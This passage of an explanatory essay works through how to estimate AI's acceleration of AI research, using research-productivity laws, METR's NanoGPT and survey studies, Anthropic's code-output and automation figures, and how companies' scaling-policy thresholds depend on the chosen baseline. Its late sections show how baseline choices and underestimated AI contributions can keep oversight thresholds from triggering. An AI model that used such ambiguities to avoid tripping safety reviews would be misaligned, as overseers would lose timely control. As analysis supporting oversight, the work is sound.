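| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Chips have the lowest β in the table, and they had to become 32 times as dense before research productivity halved. In the economy as a whole, a 23% improvement was enough to halve it. Research productivity still fell slightly faster in chips than in the whole economy, because the chip industry kept adding researchers, who used up the easier improvements sooner. AI laboratories have been expanding much faster than chip makers did, so their research productivity could fall quickly even if β is low.

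The law describes percentage gains, whereas *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses a version that describes absolute gains. Absolute gains can become easier while percentage gains become harder. With a β of 0.5, for example, doubling efficiency cuts each researcher's percentage gain by 29% but raises the absolute gain by 41%. Percentage gains are the natural choice for algorithmic progress because researchers already express it as a yearly factor.

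### Why a flat trend can hide AI's contribution

If β is positive and a laboratory keeps the same staff and chips, its no-AI rate falls as it advances. Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Suppose a laboratory with fixed inputs made 1 unit of progress a year before AI and still makes 1 unit now, but would have slowed to 0.5 without AI. Its observed speed-up is 1.0, but its AI acceleration factor is 2.0.

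The law also helps explain why the ECI could rise at a steady 15 points a year while research effort roughly tripled every year. When inputs grow by a constant percentage, progress eventually settles at a steady rate, because the extra inputs just offset the extra difficulty. A steady trend can therefore occur with or without a contribution from AI.

Progress can speed up even as each further improvement takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that this happens when the gains from more people working in parallel and sharing their methods and results outweigh the rising effort. A laboratory's observed speed-up is therefore not evidence that its research has become easier.

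### Finishing the invented laboratory's baseline

The last adjustment is to multiply the 2.73 units by the ratio of current to earlier output per unit of input. If harder problems have halved that output, the no-AI baseline is 2.73 ÷ 2 = 1.37 units a year, and the AI acceleration factor is 2 ÷ 1.37 = 1.46. AI then accounts for 0.63 of the laboratory's 2 units.

| Fall in yield since the earlier period | No-AI baseline | AI acceleration factor |
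|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| One third | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| One half | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| Two thirds | 0.91 | 2.20 |

The observed speed-up is 2.0 in every row, but AI has sped up the laboratory only if the yield has fallen by more than 27%. Difficulty matters more here than the weights on labour and compute. With the yield halved, raising the labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.7 gives a factor of 1.62, and lowering it to 0.3 gives 1.23. This range is much smaller than the one in the table.

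The fall in yield has to be estimated from evidence other than the laboratory's own recent record. Dividing the laboratory's 2 units by the 2.73 that its inputs predict would suggest that research has become 27% less productive. Adjusting the baseline by that figure would give 2 units and a factor of 1, however much AI had helped, because the calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing.

### AI uses up the easy ideas sooner

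How hard a laboratory's remaining problems are depends on how much progress it has made, which AI also affects. A laboratory that has used AI for years has probably found many improvements that it would not yet have found without AI.

In a simple example, a laboratory starts with an efficiency of 1 and doubles its inputs every year. Its β is 1, so under the law each unit of input adds a fixed absolute amount of efficiency. Without AI, the laboratory adds 1, 2 and 4 over three years and reaches 2, 4 and 8. If AI doubles what the laboratory gets from its inputs from the start, it adds 2, 4 and 8 and reaches 3, 7 and 15. The table compares the AI-assisted pace, on a logarithmic scale, with the pace in two scenarios without AI.

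| Year | Efficiency with AI | Efficiency if it never adopted AI | Factor against never adopting AI | Factor against losing AI at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 1.10 | 1.69 |

By the third year the laboratory is nearly twice as far along as it would have been without AI, but it is advancing only 10% faster. AI still doubles what the laboratory's inputs produce, but the laboratory without AI nearly keeps pace because it is working on easier problems. If the first laboratory lost its AI, it would have to tackle the harder problems with human effort alone, so the speedup measured against withdrawing AI keeps rising. A steadily improving AI could keep the speedup over the laboratory without AI higher, but a one-off improvement raises the pace only temporarily.

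The invented laboratory's halved yield likewise applies to the problems it faces today. If it had never adopted AI, it might have made less progress, and its yield might have fallen by only a third. The AI acceleration factor would then be 1.10 rather than 1.46.

### Measuring difficulty in software

Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved for more than a decade, provides unusually good data on software research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength into the reduction in computing power needed to play equally well. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's main testing platform.

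They also allowed for diminishing returns to effort by raising research inputs to a power, λ. The best fit for Stockfish had a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476. Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by about 31%, while doubling the program's efficiency would slow it by about 28%. The ratio λ ÷ β, which they call r, is the long-run percentage growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in inputs. For Stockfish, r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

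The same methods gave much weaker results for the US economy. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual level of significance, that research effort as measured by Bloom and colleagues had no effect on growth. Research effort and efficiency had risen together so closely that 67 years of data had about as much power to separate λ from β as three independent observations. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find therefore rests partly on the prior belief that more research produces more progress, which is reasonable but leaves the size of β uncertain.

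AI research has the same problem, since progress and inputs have both grown at fairly steady rates. Researchers can use such data to estimate r but not λ and β separately, and calculating the no-AI baseline requires both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate by Whitfill of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.72 would give the same ratio. With fixed inputs, doubling efficiency would halve the rate of progress under the first pair of values but cut it by 39% under the second.

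A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling research labour speeds up progress 2.6-fold, but Erdil and colleagues describe an analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. If the true λ is lower and r is right, β is lower too, and research has become harder at a slower rate than Whitfill's figures suggest.

### The cost of a 1% gain

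In July 2026, METR tried to measure the difficulty of AI research more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance the fastest, always on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

METR asked two leading contestants how long they had spent on six of their records. They reported a total of 142 hours for a combined 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model estimated 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the time spent on the contestants' six records, so METR scaled the estimate up to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement.

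The cost had stayed about the same since January 2025, even as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β in the law was close to zero. If the invented laboratory's research followed the same pattern, its yield would not have fallen and its AI acceleration factor would be back at 0.73.

METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. Before January 2025, a 1% gain cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly copying or adapting other researchers' techniques. Once they had to invent more of their own, the cost rose about twelvefold. A frontier laboratory presumably has fewer ready-made techniques to copy, so the later period is probably the better comparison, but it covers only one doubling of speed on a very small model.

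The hours are uncertain too. Both contestants thought the remaining ideas were getting scarcer, but said their own tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate. AI may also have compensated. METR knows of five contributions that contestants attributed to AI, and others may have used it without saying so. If AI saved them a growing share of their time, the problems could have become harder without any change in the hours spent.

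METR used the cost of human contributions to judge what AI agents could achieve alone. Each run started from a record set in March 2026 and cost up to $10,000, including the agents' experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, the same gain as one or two human contributions. METR then calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is more cost-effective only below that budget.

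For Opus 4.8, the horizon was $3,300 if a 1% gain cost $2,500 in human labour. It fell to $120 if the gain cost $1,000 and rose to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The agent's results were the same in all three cases, so an error in the estimated difficulty of research changes how useful AI appears, as it does for the invented laboratory. The test also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most laboratory staff now use them.

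### When a new method makes research easier

Research does not always get steadily harder. A new method can open up problems that nobody has worked on, and the first gains may be easy. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Stockfish's playing strength jumped in 2020, when its developers started using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

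Training models to reason may have had the same effect on AI research. If it gave laboratories many improvements that were easy to find, the yield of their research could have risen in 2024 even as older methods yielded less. Suppose half of the invented laboratory's research is on older methods, where the yield has halved, and half is on reasoning, where it equals the original yield. The average yield is then 75% of its old level, the no-AI baseline is 2.05 units, and the AI acceleration factor is 0.98. If the yield on reasoning were higher, the factor would be lower.

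New methods have not stopped research productivity from falling over the long run. The US figures cover decades in which researchers opened new fields, including semiconductors and gene editing, and productivity still fell 41-fold. But an estimate of AI's effect on research covers only a few years, and a single new method can dominate such a short period. Applying a long-run β to the years since 2024 could easily overstate how much harder research has become, and so overstate AI's contribution.

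Difficulty can also rise very quickly once a method is exhausted. The work of multiplying large matrices grows as a power of their size, and mathematicians lowered the exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. A constant β would miss both this kind of slowdown and the jump in Stockfish.

### Long public records as a check

Long public records of discoveries provide another way to look for AI's effect. In August 2026, METR used AI agents to collect records from several fields and analyse them for changes in pace. It took January 2026 as a likely date for AI's effects to appear. METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

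The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table covers the Firefox browser, Microsoft's products, and two widely used open-source projects, cURL (for transferring data) and OpenSSL (for encryption).

| Software | Vulnerabilities reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and possibly 9 more |
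| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

If reports continued at the same pace, the yearly total would be about 8 times the 2025 figure for cURL, 11 times for OpenSSL, 2.7 times for Firefox and 2.5 times for Microsoft. Reports that credit AI account for most of the rise for cURL and OpenSSL but little of it for Firefox and Microsoft, although people may not always disclose that they used AI.

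The rise in useful discoveries was probably smaller than the rise in reports. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In one industry database, the number of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number reported rose by 45%. Attacks can come long after a flaw is found, so that gap may partly reflect a delay. People were also spending heavily on the search. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Better tools and more effort both contributed to the increase, much as they do to the observed speed-up of a growing laboratory.

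The records for making software more efficient showed no comparable change:

- Stockfish gained about 675 points of playing strength between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.
- Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025.
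- In a contest to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Earlier contestants had made improvements of similar size.
- NanoGPT records came regularly from September 2025, after little progress in the previous eight months. METR could not tell whether this was an acceleration, and the contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the overall gain.

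These records avoid some of the problems with trends in the ECI or time horizon. Their goals and hardware stay fixed, so a laboratory cannot raise the score by training a bigger model. An outside tester plays 20,000 games between each new version of Stockfish and a fixed older version, on one machine. The Stockfish record also includes years of progress before language models could help, a much longer baseline than the handful of early models in the ECI.

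Research effort can still change when hardware is fixed, because volunteers may join or leave, and they may run more tests. Problems may also get harder, so AI could be helping even if a record stays flat. Gurobi's latest figure is from 2025, so it cannot show any change that began in 2026, and the other records had only a few months to show one.

The records could also miss the most important discoveries, because AI laboratories keep many improvements to their training methods secret. METR considers it quite plausible that the pace of such discoveries is increasing inside the laboratories. Some laboratories also restrict what outsiders can do with their models. Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 helps with requests to develop frontier language models, so public contestants may have less AI help than the company's own researchers.

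The few internal gains that companies have announced are hard to convert into a pace of progress. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving algorithms, had made one important operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. To turn such a gain into an acceleration factor, an outsider would need to know how many other gains the company had found that year and how many its researchers would have found without AI.

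## Estimating the missing rate from researchers' productivity

Some estimates of the no-AI baseline start from the people who do the research rather than from a laboratory's record of progress. They first estimate researcher uplift, then convert it into an effect on the pace of progress, and finally divide the present pace by the result:

AI acceleration factor = (researcher uplift)^(elasticity of labour)

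no-AI baseline = present rate ÷ AI acceleration factor

Suppose AI doubles what each researcher in the invented laboratory produces. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the speed-up factor is 2^0.55 = 1.46. Dividing the laboratory's 2 units a year by 1.46 gives a baseline of 1.37 units a year. The calculation from staff, chips and a halved yield gave the same factor and baseline, but only because the example's figures were chosen to make them match. For a real laboratory the two methods would probably disagree, which would mean that at least one of them was wrong.

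This method compares the rates with and without AI for the same staff, chips and problems, so it does not require records of how many chips the laboratory used to have or how easy its problems used to be. The baseline therefore describes a laboratory that faces today's problems without AI, rather than one that never adopted it.

### What researchers report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about their output with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times their output with "zero AI assistance". (A geometric mean suits multiples; answers of 2 and 8 average to 4.) METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about the speed of their work and its value,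 meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research staff | Output compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4 |
| METR's technical workers | Speed at their tasks compared with having no AI | 3 |
| METR's technical workers | Value of their work compared with having no AI, in three wordings | 1.4 to 2 |
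| METR's technical workers | Value in March 2025, from memory | 1.3 |
| METR's technical workers | Value in March 2027, as a forecast | 2.5 |

METR expected speed to rise more than value because people use AI for quick jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By METR's arithmetic, the week's work is 0.9 + (30 × 0.1) = 3.9 times as fast as without AI. If the website is only as valuable as four hours of ordinary work, the week's value hasn't changed.

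Anthropic tried to exclude such work by asking about projects that people would have done regardless. METR suspects respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think about their current tasks, which would make their answers too high. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, partly because many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question. But it finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

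Greenblatt's own guess for Anthropic, with low confidence, is 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Redwood Research's analysis defines uplift as working faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, and its exponent of 0.55 applies only to that. Estimates of how many extra colleagues AI is worth would need a lower exponent. Estimates of how much longer last week's tasks would have taken by hand could be as misleading as the website example.

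### Why people's answers are doubtful

To answer these questions, people have to imagine doing a month's work without AI. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. Someone in that position may remember what programming by hand was like, but can only guess how long the current project would have taken that way.

The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down. METR's survey respondents recalled a median uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, which is close to what those developers believed. The respondents did different work and may really have gained from AI, but the agreement between the two groups' impressions does not make either more accurate.

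The survey answers were also inconsistent in places. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should say that one month without AI would have produced half as much value, but the answers to METR's two questions on this differed noticeably. METR also expected people to say that replacing them would take more copies of themselves than months of their own time, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but the answers did not clearly show this.

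METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and lowered their answers, which may have made those answers more accurate or too low. Seven respondents gave an uplift of at least 10 on two or more measures of value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

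The sample has problems too. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed without a prior connection took part. METR finds the averages plausible, but thinks people might give lower figures if they thought about the question for longer. It recommends that AI companies also ask managers and productivity researchers, who may judge other people's gains more accurately than individuals judge their own.

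An error in the estimated uplift causes an error in the baseline. With an exponent of 0.55, the invented laboratory's no-AI baseline would be 1.66 units a year if the uplift were 1.4, and 0.93 if it were 4.

### An estimate from code output

Anthropic's records of merged code allow an estimate that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. The number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. The number was 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

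The estimate still assumes that without AI, code per person would have stayed at its old level. This is more believable than assuming that the trend in the few early ECI points would have continued, because code per person had been flat for four years. But Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

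In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much researcher uplift the rise in code implies. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumed that staff spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI had not improved the rest of their work:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. The exponent is the share of time that people used to spend on code. Half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he says that a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 2.0 if the share was a third and 4.3 if it was 70%.

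The result depends much less on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily extra code can make up for less of other research work. Kwa repeated the calculation for different values of σ.

| σ between code and other work | Code per hour compared with before AI | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
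| 1.0 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people soon have as much code as they can use and spend their time on other things. Their code output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up in coding explains the same rise. The speed-up in coding is therefore larger when each extra line is worth less, and the two effects nearly cancel.

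They cancel so closely because of a coincidence. Near σ = 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in uplift is

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time spent on code before AI. The term in square brackets is zero when M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 is very close to that. If code per person had risen 20-fold instead, the uplift would be 4.5 with a σ of 1 but only 3.4 with a σ of 0.5. As Anthropic's code output grows, the estimate will depend more on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

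If staff write only code they can use, an eightfold rise in code rules out the possibility that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. With fixed proportions, staff who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their other work, even if AI wrote code instantly, so they could use at most twice as much code.

### What the extra code is worth

AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with an uncertainty range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1.

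Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models did not seem much wordier to users. Most of the later rise, to eight times the old level, therefore probably came from something else. But the evidence about wordiness is anecdotal, and researchers with less time to read what AI writes may accept more unnecessary code.

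Some of the extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to build a visualiser for the dependencies within a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. He also tested a version of the model in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. If staff used to split their coding time equally between the two, and AI made low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast, the uplift would be 2.49. Other plausible splits gave uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66.

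Kwa's formulas assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. But researchers may spend too much time coding with AI, because it can be more fun than writing a paper or checking an experiment. A company could then merge much more code without a matching rise in research. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better at coding, whereas wordy code should inflate the line count by a more constant factor.

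Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times. If AI also made their other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate without corrections for code quality would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush suggests that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave around 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

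Rush's objection seems strong because two moderate corrections together are enough to bring the estimate below 2. Records of what the merged code does, and how much of it researchers later use, would help more than a better formula.

### From uplift to pace

Even a precise figure for uplift would leave its effect on the pace of progress uncertain. The table below converts four uplift estimates using Greenblatt's three exponents for labour and a fourth, 0.19, which comes from a claim by Anthropic.

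| Estimate of researcher uplift | Exponent 0.19 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Upper median for value in METR's survey, 2 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Kwa's formula without corrections, 2.83 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| Anthropic's survey, 4 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 |

In April 2026, Anthropic stated that its best estimates of the elasticity, combined with the uplift its staff reported, gave an overall progress multiplier below 2. Anthropic did not publish its exponent, but its estimate that doubling progress would take about ten times the present uplift, or about 40, implies one if the exponent is constant:

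40^a = 2, so a = ln 2 ÷ ln 40 = 0.19

With that exponent, the uplift of 4 makes progress 4^0.19 = 1.3 times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent, the same uplift makes progress 2.14 times as fast. If the survey's figure of 4 is right, whether progress has doubled depends only on whether the exponent is at least 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2, and a better survey cannot settle that. The survey matters more if the exponent is known to be near 0.55, because progress would then double at an uplift of about 3.5, well within the range of current estimates.

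But the exponent need not be constant. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, the first increases in labour help a lot and later ones help less. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and an uplift of 40 still exactly doubles progress. The present uplift of 4 would then speed up progress by a factor of 1.6. Anthropic's statement is consistent with both 1.3 and 1.6, so readers cannot infer the company's estimate of its present acceleration from it.

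Anthropic and Greenblatt may also mean different things by progress. Greenblatt's exponent is for algorithmic progress at a given moment and doesn't account for research getting harder. Anthropic refers to overall progress, and explains that doubling it would take far more than doubling productivity, partly because returns to research effort diminish over time. Including this effect should make the exponent lower.

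Some of the difference comes from the part of progress that researchers don't directly speed up. With Greenblatt's split between algorithms and larger training runs, an uplift of 4 raises algorithmic progress 2.14-fold but overall progress only about 1.76-fold. Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of 5.3. Greenblatt believes the figure would be about 8 under a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Both numbers are far below Anthropic's 40, so including larger training runs in the definition of progress explains only a small part of the disagreement.

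METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold does not determine the exponent either. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) attributes the rise to AI's help rather than to more training compute. If AI caused the whole rise by raising uplift to 4, the exponent would be 0.46. But this calculation assumes that new staff, more compute for experiments and human discoveries contributed nothing, so it is not independent evidence of how much AI contributed.

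### A no-AI baseline in ECI points

The best models have recently gained about 16 ECI points a year. Dividing that pace by an estimate of overall acceleration gives a no-AI baseline to compare with earlier trends. This assumes that uplift across the frontier laboratories is similar to Anthropic's.

| Estimate | Overall AI acceleration factor | No-AI baseline, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55 and exponent of 0.55 | 1.18 | 13.5 |
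| Anthropic's uplift of 4 and implied constant exponent | 1.30 | 12 |
| Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 and Greenblatt's exponent | 1.44 | 11 |
| Anthropic's uplift of 4 and Greenblatt's exponent | 1.76 | 9 |

The first, third and fourth rows apply the exponent only to the two-thirds of progress that comes from algorithms. The second row applies it to all progress, as Anthropic's wording suggests.

All four baselines lie between 8.3 points a year, the pace before April 2024, and about 15, the pace since then. If AI was helping laboratories little in early 2025, each estimate implies that their unaided pace has fallen since. A fall from 15 points a year to 13.5 would be unremarkable, because research gets harder. A fall to 9 would be a loss of about 40%, even though the laboratories had added staff and chips. That could happen if the early gains from reasoning models ran out quickly, but the size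 of that fall makes the combination of a fourfold uplift and a high exponent harder to believe.

The comparison also combines different periods. The pace of 16 points a year covers August 2025 to September 2026, whereas Anthropic's staff described their work in March 2026 with a then-new model. Their average uplift while developing the models released in that period was probably lower, which would put the baseline closer to the present rate.

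### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also publishes a measure that requires no estimate of what people would have done without AI. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

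Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. These records describe work that happened, so Anthropic can repeat the measurement every few months without asking anyone to imagine working by hand. The share of code that Claude writes has the same advantage. Neither measure has a unit of time, though, so neither shows the pace of progress or how much work people would have done themselves.

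For example, Claude might lead 26% of the invented laboratory's work in each of three cases:

- The work would not have happened without AI and adds almost nothing to research. Researcher uplift is close to 1.
- The work would have taken staff 26% of their time and now takes almost none. They can use that time to do more of everything, so uplift is 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35.
- The tasks are unusually slow by hand and would have taken half of everyone's time. Uplift is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

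With an exponent of 0.55, the AI acceleration factors would be 1.0, 1.18 and 1.46. These cases also assume that supervision takes no time and that AI does not help with the other 74% of the work. But more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above in August, so AI was doing large parts of many tasks it did not lead.

The rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that AI's contribution grew at least 26-fold either. A task counts towards the 26% once it moves from AL3 to AL4. If Claude already did most of a task in February under close direction and needed less direction by August, the task would move up a level even if the person saved only a few minutes.

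AI can therefore lead a high share of the work while accelerating research only slightly. Redwood Research similarly considers the fraction of work that AI does hard to convert into uplift. AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than every employee working ten times as fast, because people may still spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do.

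## Doubled progress as a safety threshold, and Anthropic's test of it

Several AI companies have written safety rules for themselves under which they plan to take stronger precautions once AI has sped up AI research by a certain amount, so they also need a baseline. They have chosen different baselines, and Anthropic changed its choice twice in 2026.

The choice has practical consequences. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a company that crosses the threshold must get an outside review of any risk report it redacts heavily. If Anthropic crosses the threshold with a clear lead over its competitors, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

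### The pace each company compares with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic defined this as a year in which effective compute grew by as much as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year (35 × 35, rounded down).

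The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept 2018–2024 as the reference period, and set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress from that period into one. Some readers thought this meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant doubling overall progress in AI capabilities. It adopted new wording in April, which it described as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

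The new wording did change the baseline, however. In the April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also has to be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity. Anthropic had replaced a historical average, which people can at least try to measure, with something close to the no-AI baseline. (A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold, whatever the pace.)

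Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Doubling algorithmic progress alone would therefore not reach Anthropic's threshold.

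In July, Anthropic added a further condition. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the expected no-AI rate and the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose the invented laboratory now makes 2 units a year, would make 0.9 without AI, and once kept up 1.2 for three generations before it had AI tools. Its pace is more than double its expected no-AI rate, so it would meet the April condition on pace, but it would need 2.4 units a year to meet the July condition.

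The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures acceleration against 2024. One sign of the highest risk level for self-improvement is a generational gain, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. A lower level applies when AI helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Researchers already had chatbots and autocomplete that year, so this is a frozen-tools comparison. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to acceleration from "historical rates" without specifying the years.

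The table below roughly converts these rules into public ECI points. For comparison, the best models have recently gained about 16 points a year.

| Rule | Reference pace, points a year | Pace needed |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2018–2024 average (Anthropic until April 2026) | 8.3 | 17 |
| Twice the expected no-AI rate (Anthropic from April) | 9 to 13.5 | 18 to 27 |
| Twice the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help (added in July) | 15, if the trend since April 2024 qualifies | 30 |
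| Five times the pace of 2024 (OpenAI) | 13.6 | 68 |

The 8.3 comes from an index that starts only in December 2021, and the range in the second row comes from the estimates based on researchers' productivity. The pace for 2024 combines the slopes before and after April 2024. Even so, the differences between the rows are large. The industry is at less than a quarter of the pace in the last row. It has nearly reached the pace in the first, though perhaps for reasons that have little to do with AI assistance.

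All three companies leave important terms unclear. Anthropic does not explain how it would estimate the expected rate, or when AI's contributions became "significant". Its 2025 rule concerned the world's most capable model, but its current rule concerns "AI progress", which could mean the industry's progress or Anthropic's own. OpenAI does not define a generational gain, and its example comes from the first months of reasoning models, when gains may have been unusually easy to find. A baseline that fast makes a fivefold acceleration very hard to reach.

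### If the reference period moves

"Historical rates" could mean the rates in a fixed period or in the most recent few years. Suppose a laboratory's pace grows by 30% every year. After three years its pace is more than double what it was at the start, and after five years it is 3.7 times the starting pace. If the baseline is instead always the pace two years earlier, the ratio stays at 1.69 and never reaches a threshold of 2, however long the growth continues.

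A fixed period has the opposite weakness, because new staff and chips alone can double the pace of progress. Anthropic therefore also asks what caused the increase, but then has to decide how much of it to credit to AI.

The reference pace in Anthropic's July rule could also move. It is the fastest pace reached without significant help from AI, so it can no longer rise once AI contributes significantly. But as long as Anthropic judges AI's contributions to be insignificant, every faster pace that lasts three generations becomes the new reference. Underestimating AI's contribution would therefore also make the threshold harder to cross later.

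### How Anthropic measured its own pace

Anthropic first applied the April rule to Claude Mythos Preview, five days after the rule took effect. It started with the observed speed-up because it considers any speed-up a reason to investigate whether AI caused it.

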